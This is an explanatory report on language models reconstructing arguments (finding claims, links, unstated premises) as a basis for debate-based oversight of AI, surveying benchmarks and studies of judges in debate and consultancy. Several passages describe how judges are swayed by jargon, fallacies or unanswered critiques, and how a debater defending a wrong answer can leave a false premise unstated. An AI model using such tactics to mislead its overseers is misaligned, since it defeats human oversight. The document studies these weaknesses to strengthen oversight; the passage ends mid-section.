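# Argument reconstruction by language models as a foundation for debate-based oversight

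## Arguments, debate and what a judge has to understand

Argument reconstruction means restating an argument so that its claim, the reasons for the claim, the steps from those reasons to the claim, and any objections along the way are all explicit. Critical thinking courses teach it, and researchers now ask language models to do it too. It matters for AI safety because in several proposals for supervising advanced AI, models argue for or against an answer and a person or a weaker model judges what to believe. The arguments help little if the judge misunderstands them.

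### The oversight problem

Developers train today's language models partly by having people, or other models standing in for them, rate the models' answers. Training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer the raters prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far that condition holds. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot doing a backflip, that a person cannot perform but can judge by the result. In the hardest cases the person cannot judge the result either, because the answer is too hard to understand without help or has a flaw too subtle to notice. Supervising models on tasks like these is the problem of scalable oversight. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that people will often be unable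 to tell whether a superhuman system's justification for its behaviour is valid. So asking the system to explain itself does not solve the problem, because people then have to judge its argument instead of its answer.

AI outputs can be hard to oversee because of their volume as well as their difficulty. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, distinguish outputs that are too hard for any human to judge from outputs that experts could judge but that arrive too fast and in too great a number. Software already has the second problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

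### Debate, critique and consultancy

In debate, two models argue for competing answers in front of a judge. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater states an answer, the debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now knows the fact that the choice depends on.

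In critique, one model answers and another looks for faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a model receives a question and an answer and writes a criticism of the answer in ordinary language. In one example, the answer describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The hope is that a person can check a fault more easily than find it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the format to code written by models.

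There is no clear boundary between critique and debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use "debate" for a set-up in which a generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it and a weaker model judges. One variant adds a turn in which the generator answers the critic. Debate papers often call such a turn a rebuttal round, but "reply turn" is less ambiguous because "rebuttal" has a narrower meaning in the study of arguments.

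In consultancy, the judge hears from a single consultant and no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions the consultant, who has to argue for the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. Their debaters and consultants were people who had read a short story that the judges had not. Judges got 84% of the questions right after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, conceded that assigning the consultant's side at random makes consultancy rather easy to beat. They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and found their model judges equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. This result matters outside the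 laboratory too, because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a consultancy.

### The parts of an argument

For example, two sides might disagree about a patch, a small change to a piece of software. One side says, "The patch is safe to deploy. It passed all 400 tests, and the engineer who reviewed it has ten years of experience." The other answers, "The tests do not cover the payment module." The first replies, "The patch does not touch that module."

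The *conclusion* is the claim that the speaker wants accepted, here that the patch is safe to deploy. It comes first in this text, as is common in ordinary writing. A *premise* is a claim that gives a reason for the conclusion, and this argument states two, the test result and the engineer's experience. An *inference* is the step from premises to conclusion. A premise *supports* a claim when it gives a reason to accept that claim. The two stated premises support the conclusion separately, so if the test result were worthless, the engineer's experience would still be a reason to accept the conclusion. Argumentation theorists call such premises *convergent*, and they call premises *linked* when each needs the other to support the conclusion.

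The engineer's ten years of experience support nothing unless the engineer approved the patch, and nobody says that this happened. A claim that an argument needs but does not express is an *unstated premise*, and an argument with one is an enthymeme. Unstated premises are common. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reconstruct 3,175 arguments, and GPT-5.2 classified about 41% of the resulting premises as implicit in the original. The share depends on how strict the reconstruction is. Most of these reconstructions aimed at *validity*, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and making an everyday argument valid takes many added premises. A looser standard would presumably need fewer.

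An *attack* is any reason against a premise, a conclusion or an inference. "It passed only 396 of the tests" would attack a premise. "The patch crashed the test server this morning" would attack the conclusion, which would make it a *rebuttal*. The objection in the example is an *undercut*, an attack on the inference. The objector accepts that the patch passed all 400 tests and does not claim that it is unsafe, but denies that passing those tests shows it to be safe.

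The distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters comes from the philosopher John Pollock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt the usual connection between premises and conclusion. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red, which is ordinarily a reason to think it is red. Someone who learns that red lights are shining on the object loses that reason, but has not learned that the object is some other colour.

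Not everyone uses these terms this way. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Its undercut is that the sprinkler ran overnight, which fits Pollock's usage, but its rebuttal is that the lawn isn't wet, which attacks the premise. Two studies can therefore report scores for finding "rebuttals" and be counting different things.

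An *argument map* shows all of this as a graph, with claims as the nodes and links for what supports or attacks what. Here is the full map of the patch dispute, with the unstated premises in brackets:

```
CONCLUSION: The patch is safe to deploy.
│
├─ SUPPORT: It passed all 400 tests.
│  (unstated: The tests would expose any serious fault in the patch.)
│  │
│  └─ UNDERCUT of this support: The tests do not cover the payment module.
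│     (unstated: The patch could cause a fault in the payment module.)
│     │
│     └─ UNDERCUT of this objection: The patch does not touch that module.
│        (unstated: A patch cannot break a module it does not touch.)
│
└─ SUPPORT: The engineer who reviewed it has ten years of experience.
   (unstated: The engineer approved the patch.)
   (unstated: Engineers that experienced seldom approve an unsafe patch.)
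```

The reply is also an undercut. It accepts that the tests skip the payment module but denies that this matters for the patch.

Other careful readers would map the argument slightly differently. If the map includes the premise that the tests would expose any serious fault, the objection could equally be drawn as a direct attack on that premise. In both maps, the objection weakens the support from the tests but doesn't affect the support from the engineer. A judge who mistook the objection for a rebuttal would wrongly conclude that someone had shown the patch to be dangerous.

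The most useful line in the map is probably the last one under the reply, that a patch cannot break a module it does not touch. This is false as a general claim about software. If the patch changes a shared library that the payment module calls, payments can fail even though nobody edited the payment code. The dispute therefore depends on an assumption that neither side stated, and a judge who has identified it knows to ask whether the patch changes any code the payment module relies on.

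### Reading with a map and without one

Reconstruction can be a separate step in oversight. A model reads the exchange and produces a map of the arguments, which the judge uses alone or alongside the transcript. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system like this that prompts a language model in stages to identify the claims, find the main conclusion, and then work outward to the claims that support or attack it. People can inspect and correct the map, but a judge who trusts a bad map will inherit its mistakes.

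Reconstruction also matters when nobody draws an argument map. A debater has to understand the opponent's argument to answer it, a critic has to understand a solution to find its weak step, and a judge has to see which objections were answered. Experiments on debate usually don't record how participants understood the arguments, so researchers have to infer misreadings from the verdicts.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 participants judged AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an anchoring framing, without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the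 real culprit. The researchers left the opposing speeches unchanged, so the judges had to notice the tricks without a debater pointing them out. The 88 participants who could later identify which side was using the tricks had sided with it 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else. This is a correlation, and the researchers asked only after the verdict, but it is what one would expect if recognising a bad argument protects a judge from it.

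Model judges can also fail by not treating an objection as something to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems and compared debate with consultancy. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings. In the other two, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as judge and Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B as judge, the judges summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony and checked less than they had without a critic. In the patch dispute, such a judge would record that one side has concerns about the payment module without looking at which modules the tests cover. The study does not establish how much of the failure came from this habit, because in the same two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

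How much a debate helps also depends on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters on little-known topics in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068). The models were much more accurate than the humans before the debate, so the sizes of the changes are hard to compare. Still, a debate that makes a judge less accurate is a problem for any plan to use models as judges. The judge may have misread the exchange, but there are other possible explanations.

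### Measuring agreement with F1 and kappa

Studies of reconstruction mostly report two kinds of number. *F1* compares a system's output with an answer key. Suppose the correct map of a text has five links, and a model proposes six, of which three are right. Its precision, the share of its proposals that are right, is 3/6 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of the true links that it found, is 3/5 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

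F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system that proposed a link between every pair of claims would have perfect recall but a poor F1.

Precision and recall count equally here, which may not be what a user wants. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision in OpenAI's deployed code reviewer, reasoning that engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They preferred the opposite trade-off for the automated checks that score a model's code during training.

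Some papers on judges report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Macro-F1 is low for a judge that always gives the same verdict, even when its accuracy is high. If 90 out of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all of them, it is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is about 0.95 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

*Kappa* measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Say that two people label the same 100 attacks as rebuttals or undercuts:

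| | Second annotator: rebuttal | Second annotator: undercut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: rebuttal** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **First annotator: undercut** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 cases. But both use the label "rebuttal" 80% of the time, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would match in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. If both annotators had used each label half of the time and still agreed on 80 cases, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

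Kappa affects how to interpret F1 scores, because annotators write the answer key. When trained annotators agree only weakly about which claims attack which, a model's low F1 may partly reflect a different interpretation of the text from the annotator's.

F1 is also limited as a measure for oversight because it weights every link equally. In the patch dispute, a model might present the reply, "The patch does not touch that module", as another reason for deploying the patch, with no connection to the objection. This single misplaced link makes the objection look unanswered, and a judge working from the map might well block a safe patch. A model that drew the objection as an attack on the unstated premise about the tests could lose the same number of points without changing the verdict.

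Whether oversight can rely on a model's reading of arguments depends on which steps of reconstruction the model does reliably and which of its errors would change a verdict. An average score does not show either. Most published measurements come from models from 2025 or early 2026, so they do not show the limit of what the stronger models released since then can do.

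## Finding the claims, the premises and the links between them

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments from text, and most measurements of how well models do the first stage of reconstruction come from research on it. Researchers usually divide this stage into four steps. A system marks the passages that belong to an argument, labels each one as a claim or a premise, decides which passages are connected, and labels each connection as support or attack. "Claim" here includes intermediate conclusions as well as the main one.

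### The four steps on a short text

Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, reproduce a short text about recycling together with the map that annotators drew for it. In paraphrase, it has five passages:

1. Separating rubbish properly is annoying.
2. Smelly bin bags fill the kitchen, and somebody has to sort them into different bins.
3. Germany still produces far too much rubbish.
4. Burning what people should have recycled wastes resources.
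5. Berliners should become pioneers in waste separation.

The first step keeps all five. A longer text would also contain sentences that only introduce the subject, and a system should leave those out. In the second step, passage 5 is the main claim and the rest are premises. The third step involves the most decisions. Five passages form 20 ordered pairs, since passage 2 can support passage 1 without passage 1 supporting passage 2, but the annotators drew only four connections. The fourth step says what kind each one is:

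```
(5) Berliners should become pioneers in waste separation.
│
└─ ATTACK: (1) Separating rubbish properly is annoying.
   │
   ├─ SUPPORT for (1): (2) Smelly bags, different bins.
   │
   └─ UNDERCUT of the attack: (3) Germany produces too much rubbish,
      joined by (4) burning recyclable material wastes resources.
```

Passages 3 and 4 accept that sorting is a nuisance but deny that this is a good enough reason against it.

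If a model mistakes passage 1 for small talk and skips it in the first step, all four connections are lost, because each depends on that passage. The later steps cannot restore the connections, since they use only the passages that the first step kept. The model would probably attach passages 3 and 4 to the conclusion as ordinary reasons. The result would look like a sensible argument, but a judge could not tell from it that the writer had considered and answered an objection.

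Errors also compound, because a system can get a link right only if it has found the passages at both ends. If it finds 60% of the passages and its misses are independent of each other, it can get at most about 36% of the links right.

### The corpora and their annotators

Researchers score these steps against corpora, which are collections of texts that people have annotated by hand. Four of them appear often:

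| Corpus | Texts | What the annotators marked |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 402 English essays from an online forum where writers ask for feedback | 2,257 claims and 3,832 premises, with support and attack links |
| Argumentative microtexts | 112 very short texts, and later 171 more from crowd workers | Claims and premises, with support links and several kinds of attack |
| AbstRCT | 500 medical texts, mostly abstracts of randomised trials | Major claims, claims and premises, with support, attack and partial attack links |
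| Web discourse | Informal online texts on six controversies about education | 195 claims and 538 premises |

Three people, one of them an expert, annotated the essays. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) cites a human upper bound of 0.886 macro-F1 for finding and labelling the claims and premises in this corpus. The figure reflects how far the annotators agreed with one another. A system that scores higher has matched one answer key more closely than a second annotator would, which does not mean it has read the essays better than people do. The bound does not cover the links, on which people may well agree less.

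Agreement presumably depends on the kind of text. Forum essays tend to have a clear structure and signal it with words such as "because", while the web discourse corpus has loose syntax and arguments that the writer only hints at. But even the tidy recycling text has more than one defensible map. Its annotators connected no supporting premise directly to the conclusion, though the excess of rubbish is surely also a direct reason for separating waste. A model that linked the two directly would lose points.

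### How prompted models score

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turned 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks, 16 of them on argument mining, and tested eleven models. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did best. It averaged 0.597 on the mining tasks with four worked examples in the prompt, and 0.536 with none. Telling it to think step by step gave 0.542, so the examples helped more than the extra reasoning. The best open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.527.

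These averages mix tasks of very different difficulty. In 12 of the 16 tasks, the model receives a passage or a pair of passages and only has to choose a label. In the other four, it receives a whole document and has to divide it into argumentative and non-argumentative parts. On the web discourse version of this task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212. The best score was 0.270, by Mistral-22B after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), in this case with examples from the same corpus. A passage counts as correct only if it matches the annotators' passage exactly, so one that starts a word too early is wrong.

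Pirozelli and colleagues tested their staged system on easier material and marked it more leniently. They used 42 short arguments from an argumentation textbook, averaging 332 characters, and a colleague compared the system's maps with the textbook's diagrams, ignoring small differences in wording. The system identified the main conclusion correctly in 92.5% of cases and found the components (the claims and premises) with an F1 of 0.757. It got 81% of the links it could be tested on right, excluding arguments where its map and the diagram shared fewer than two components. They ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but do not say which model produced which score. The maps also varied considerably between runs.

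The 92.5% matters a good deal because the system works outward from the main conclusion, so a wrong starting point would misplace everything that follows. The mistakes occurred when the system merged a premise with the conclusion, or when the writer had left the conclusion unstated, a case it cannot handle.

On the standard corpora, with exact matching, the results look quite different. Pirozelli and colleagues report two runs of their system, one in which it found the components itself and one in which they supplied the annotators' components. They compare both with a fine-tuned system that Gaku Morio and colleagues published in 2022. The F1 scores for links, whatever their type, were:

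| System | Components | AbstRCT | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Found by the system | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| Morio and colleagues | Found by the system | 0.397 | 0.557 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Supplied | 0.515 | 0.229 |

The 0.515 on AbstRCT, which the paper presents as an improvement of almost 12 points over the state of the art, comes from a system that was given the correct components. Morio and colleagues' older system had to find them itself, as its separate score of 0.709 for finding components on AbstRCT shows. When both systems work from raw text, the newer one's link score is about half the older one's. Even with the components supplied, the newer system had a lower macro-F1 over the types of link, 0.235 against 0.339, so it did worse on the rarer types.

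The drop from 0.515 to 0.208 shows how errors in finding components carry over to links. On its own, the system found AbstRCT components with an F1 of 0.597. If that is treated as the chance of finding each end of a link, the expected link score is 0.597 × 0.597 × 0.515 ≈ 0.18, close to the observed 0.208. The same calculation for the essays gives about 0.025, several times the actual 0.004. But the paper's figures for the essays are not very consistent. One table gives an F1 of 0.330 for finding components, while an appendix shows it approaching zero when the match has to be exact. The near-zero link score fits the appendix better.

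### Links between components that the model already has

The system had the correct passages, so mistakes about where a passage begins cannot explain its 0.229 on essays. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, studied linking on its own. They gave models the components of 80 of the essays and asked them to label pairs as support, attack or no link. They considered only pairs within a paragraph, where the great majority of the annotated links are. Pirozelli and colleagues' system could also link components across paragraphs. This gave it many more chances to draw a link that the annotators had not, which may account for part of its low score.

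Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, reached a macro-F1 of 0.578 on the 2,407 pairs, but its F1 for attacks was only 0.412. Baba and Chudziak then had two copies of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, argue for the two most likely labels while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged. Debating every pair lowered the macro-F1 to 0.561. Debating only the 14% of pairs on which the first model was unsure gave 0.585, with 0.427 for attacks. This gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is too small to mean much, because only 42 of the pairs were attacks and the researchers chose the confidence threshold by comparing results on the same test pairs.

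Attacks are the links that a debate judge needs most, and here the models get them wrong most often. They are hard to find and to score because they are rare. Only 42 of the 2,407 pairs are attacks, so a model that wrongly labels 2% of the other pairs as attacks produces more false attacks than there are real ones.

A newer model has done well on a related but simpler task. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a text argues for or against a given topic. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was right 91.9% of the time on Args.me, a collection from debate websites, and 78.0% of the time on the UKP corpus, whose sentences can also count as no argument. Asking the question in four wordings and taking a vote raised these figures to 92.4% and 80.4%. These results don't measure whether GPT-5.2 can tell which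 sentence in a text supports which other sentence, because deciding that a sentence opposes the death penalty, for example, requires only the sentence and the topic.

The errors are still informative because some would carry over to maps. The most common error on the UKP corpus was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument, and GPT-5.2 was among the models that did this most often. On the death penalty, 43% of the three best models' errors were neutral statements classified as opposition. One such sentence only described how courts had moved from free to guided discretion in sentencing. The models seem to have attributed to it the position that people who raise such points usually hold. In a map, this error would turn background information into an extra premise or objection.

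Models also struggled with sentences that use "but", "although" or "however" to contrast two points. In one example, the speaker says they strongly support the right to bear arms, but that something has to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The main point comes after the "but". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave priority to the part before it, and GPT-5.2 also had trouble with sentences of this type. Debaters often concede a small point before making a larger one, and a reader who mistakes the concession for the main point will get the speaker's position backwards.

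### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuned models, even small ones, often score far above prompted ones. Savingy and Yun tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, on pairs of arguments from eight datasets. The labels were support, attack and no relation, in equal numbers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The model scored 36.0% with one example of each label in the prompt and 87.2% after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples. When the task was to tell claims from premises, fine-tuning raised its score from 75.5% to 89.6%.

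Fine-tuning on relations made the model worse at telling claims from premises, though. Its score fell from 73.5%, achieved without examples before any fine-tuning, to 50.8%, about what guessing between two labels would give. Training one model on all eight of the study's tasks together avoided this problem, with scores of 88.3% on relations and 90.7% on claims and premises. The relation scores also overstate how well the models would do on real documents, because the study used an equal mix of labels, while most pairs of passages in real documents have no link.

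That difference in the mix of labels affects how the two approaches compare. Baba and Chudziak fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model from 2019, on the essays in their natural proportions. With labels weighted by frequency, RoBERTa-large beat their best Gemini-based system, 0.721 to 0.672, mainly by recognising pairs with no link. Its F1 for attacks was only 0.167, compared with 0.427 for the Gemini-based system. Someone who wants a map with few false links might therefore prefer the fine-tuned model, but it would be the worse choice for finding objections.

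To find the components, Elguendouze and colleagues trained models to copy out a text and insert tags around its claims and premises. They scored the output word by word, so a passage with a slightly wrong boundary still got most of the credit. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 on the essays, which appears to beat both the human upper bound of 0.886 and the 0.867 of an older system that used hand-designed features.

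However, the 0.893 depends on how the researchers treated copying errors. Llama-3 failed to reproduce about 8% of the text exactly. The strict scoring left out words that no longer lined up with the original, including words after a copying error. When the researchers realigned the two texts and scored the recovered parts, the result fell to 0.845. That is below the strongest earlier system's 0.867, although the paper states that Llama-3 beats that system under every method of scoring.

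After realignment, Llama-3 also scored almost the same as GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, which scored 0.841. Since Llama-3 is far better at nearly every task that requires understanding a text, the similar scores suggest that fine-tuning probably taught both models the annotators' habits, such as where they start a passage and what they call a claim. Learning these habits helps a model score well on this corpus, but it is unclear how much it helps with anything else.

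Without fine-tuning, all the models in this study scored below 0.23 on every corpus. These scores are weak evidence about how well the models read arguments. Given one example, Llama-3 reproduced only 55% of the essay text correctly, so much of its low score comes from copying errors. The researchers deliberately left out larger and newer models, which would probably copy much better.

### Learning arguments or learning datasets

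In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested whether what a model learns from one corpus carries over to another. They used 17 datasets and the simplest task in the field, deciding whether a sentence is an argument. Their four models were BERT and three of its relatives, all small models that classify text rather than generate it. They trained each model on one dataset and then tested it on all 17.

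When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, the best model for each dataset averaged a macro-F1 of 0.79. In tests on other datasets, 97% of scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5. Guessing would score about 0.5, since half the examples were arguments.

A second experiment tested what the models had learned. Feger and colleagues removed punctuation, common function words and connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which together make up about half of an average sentence. One essay sentence about adding transport routes became "increase routes people transport easily". Connectives and grammar show that somebody is giving a reason, so a model that had learned to recognise reasoning should score much lower without them. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT lost at most 0.02 on average in the tests across datasets. Losses within a single dataset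 were often small too; on the UKP corpus, for example, the best score fell from 0.79 to 0.78. These three models must have relied largely on the remaining topic words. The fourth model, WRAP, had received extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. It lost more, 0.05, but it also transferred best of the four, which fits the idea that it had learned something about how arguments work.

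Models may also transfer poorly because the datasets define arguments differently, and a model that understands a text can still fail a test that uses a definition it was not trained on. Some datasets count any sentence that contains a claim, while others require evidence or reasoning. One dataset identifies arguments by five phrases, including "if", "so" and "but". Models trained and tested on it reached 0.96, the highest score in the study, but fell to 0.59 or lower when those phrases were removed.

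The study doesn't show that large language models have the same weakness. A prompted model hasn't been trained on the dataset, at least not deliberately, so it has had less chance to learn the dataset's shortcuts. The weakness does seem to return when such models are fine-tuned. Ajjour and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 45 of their tasks and tested them on the one left out. When the left-out task was dividing up the web discourse texts, every model did worse than when it had trained on those texts, and the best scored 0.207. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher, 0.212, with no special training. The fine-tuned models had learned little from the other corpora, including three for the same task, that they could use on this one.

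This counts against choosing a fine-tuned miner for oversight based on its benchmark scores. A debate about a software patch or a safety case is very different from a student essay or a medical abstract, and nobody has annotated thousands of such debates to train on. Prompted models score lower, but their scores are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material.

### Misreading or strict marking

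Models may score low in this field because they misread arguments, or because they read them acceptably but give answers that are not identical to the annotators'. The recycling text shows how much the second problem can lower scores. Suppose a model treats passages 3 and 4 as a single passage. This changes nothing important in the argument, and most readers would call the resulting map correct. But only three of the model's four passages exactly match one of the annotators' five, for an F1 of 0.67, and only two of its three connections match one of the annotators' four, for an F1 of 0.57.

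Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system often did this, merging sentences that the annotators had separated. They also scored the system without requiring an exact match. When a passage counted as found if it overlapped with the annotators' passage by about 60%, the F1 for components was around 0.82 on the essays and 0.68 on AbstRCT. Both scores were still above 0.60 when the required overlap was 80%, and the essay score fell sharply only above 90%.

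The web discourse results also suggest that the scoring method affects the scores. In *ArgBench*, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.210 on this corpus with exact matching. Elguendouze and colleagues scored word by word, and their Llama-3-8B reached 0.562 on the same corpus, even though it also had to tell claims from premises. The training differed too, and the word-by-word figure may be somewhat generous for the reason already described. Still, so large a gap between such similar models is hard to explain without the difference in scoring.

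Annotators' labels are open to question too. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection*, an earlier version of work by Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), describes cases where the model's choice between claim and premise differed from the answer key but was arguably better. It does not report how common such cases are. In the study by Pietroń and colleagues, an annotator rechecked all 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the UKP labels. The annotator judged 46% of them to be borderline, but still considered the model wrong in 355 of the 442 cases, or 80%. Correcting the remainder in the model's favour would raise its accuracy on this topic from about 78% to about 82%. Only one person did the relabelling, on one topic, and nobody checked the sentences on which the model and the labels had agreed, but the result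 suggests that disputable labels explain a minority of the errors.

The two explanations therefore apply to different steps. Strict marking explains much of the poor performance at finding components, and a judge loses little when a passage starts a few words late. It cannot explain the link scores of 0.229 on whole essays and 0.427 for attacks within a paragraph, because those models were given the correct passages. Some of those errors will be alternative maps that a reasonable reader would accept, like the second way of drawing the recycling argument. We don't know how many, because neither study had people recheck the disputed links, as Pietroń and colleagues did for their sentences. Until someone does, it is safer for a judge to assume that a map from a model of this generation contains roughly the right claims, but that its links, especially attacks, need checking against the text.

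## Supplying the premises an argument leaves unstated

An argument map can place every stated claim correctly and still lack the most important part of the argument. In the patch dispute, nobody stated the weakest premise, which was that a patch cannot break a module it does not touch. A system that supplies such premises has to write new sentences and attribute them to the speaker. Its errors are harder to catch than argument mining errors because the text contains no passage to check them against.

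### Why arguments leave premises out

Speakers usually omit a premise because everyone already accepts it. Someone who recommends an umbrella because it is raining does not add that getting wet is unpleasant. But Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) point out in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* that the same habit lets doubtful claims pass unnoticed. One of their examples is a person who refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The argument depends on the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility, but the person never states it, so a listener has no explicit claim to dispute.

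There is some evidence that people challenge a claim less when it is left unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk describe research by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters largely didn't challenge contestable claims that a slogan only implied, such as the claim that the left would bring in property taxes. People immediately resisted the same claims when pilot versions of the slogans stated them openly.

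A debater who has to defend a wrong answer has a reason to leave the false step unstated. In a consultancy, there is no opposing debater to state it. If a reconstruction includes the missing step, the judge can check it.

### Three ways to fill one gap

"It passed all 400 tests" does not by itself establish that the patch is safe to deploy. At least three premises could fill the gap:

| Candidate premise | Is it believable? | Does the conclusion follow? |
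|---|---|---|
| Software that passes its tests has no faults. | No | Yes |
| A patch that passes its tests is more likely to be safe than one that fails them. | Yes | No |
| These tests would expose any serious fault in this patch. | It depends on the tests | Yes, if "safe" means free of serious faults |

The top candidate is too strong. Any programmer can refute it without looking at the patch, so a judge who reads the argument this way will reject it for a reason unrelated to the dispute. The middle candidate is too weak. Nobody would deny it, but the speaker's conclusion still doesn't follow when it is added. The bottom candidate is plausible, and it also shows why the objection about the payment module matters, because tests that skip that module might not expose a serious fault there.

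People who fill such gaps by hand rarely write the same thing. In 2016 Boltužić and Šnajder asked annotators to supply the missing premises between pairs of claims from online debates. The annotators' wording overlapped by only 32%, according to Pastor and Oostdijk. *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* (2021) notes that the number of premises they thought necessary also varied widely.

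Even deciding whether something is missing is hard. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three trained annotators read each of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration and decide whether it contained an enthymeme. The annotators' agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. They were supposed to count only missing claims that took a stance on one of the two topics, so some of the disagreement may be about that rule. Most annotators also found doing this work for more than two hours a day excruciating.

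No answer key can therefore list every acceptable premise, and a model whose premise differs from the annotator's has not necessarily misread the argument.

### Charity and its risk

The usual rule for choosing among candidate premises is the principle of charity, under which the reader prefers the strongest sensible reading of an unclear passage. This helps the reader avoid the straw man, the fallacy of attacking a weaker argument than the one the speaker gave. For example, it would be a straw man to attribute "Software that passes its tests has no faults" to the patch's defender.

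Charity carries the opposite risk, because a generous reader can repair a bad argument. In the patch dispute, a charitable reader will assume that the reviewing engineer approved the patch. If the engineer had asked for changes instead, the map would contain a good reason for deploying that nobody gave. A debater who had carefully said "the engineer who reviewed it", and not "approved it", would have benefited from the reader's assumption.

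When an added premise makes an argument stronger, it can be hard to tell whether the reader has repaired the argument or understood it correctly. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a newspaper comment in which someone argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, even though most people drink it as children. The paper's answer key gives the unstated premise as "milk is similar to marijuana", and the paper calls this a false analogy. A more generous reader would take the commenter to mean that using one thing before another does not make it the cause. That argument is much better, and the commenter may well have meant it.

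Unlike the commenter, a debater is available to settle the question. The model can mark the premises it adds to a reconstruction, and the judge can ask the debater to accept or reject them in the next turn. If the debater rejects "The engineer approved the patch", the judge learns that the engineer's experience was never a reason for deploying.

### Why validity is cheap

It might seem that logic could choose among the candidates, since the right premise ought to make the argument valid. Validity does rule out the premise that was too weak. But it cannot do much more than that, because one simple addition makes any argument valid:

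```
Premise:     The moon is full.
Added:       If the moon is full, the patch is safe to deploy.
Conclusion:  The patch is safe to deploy.
```

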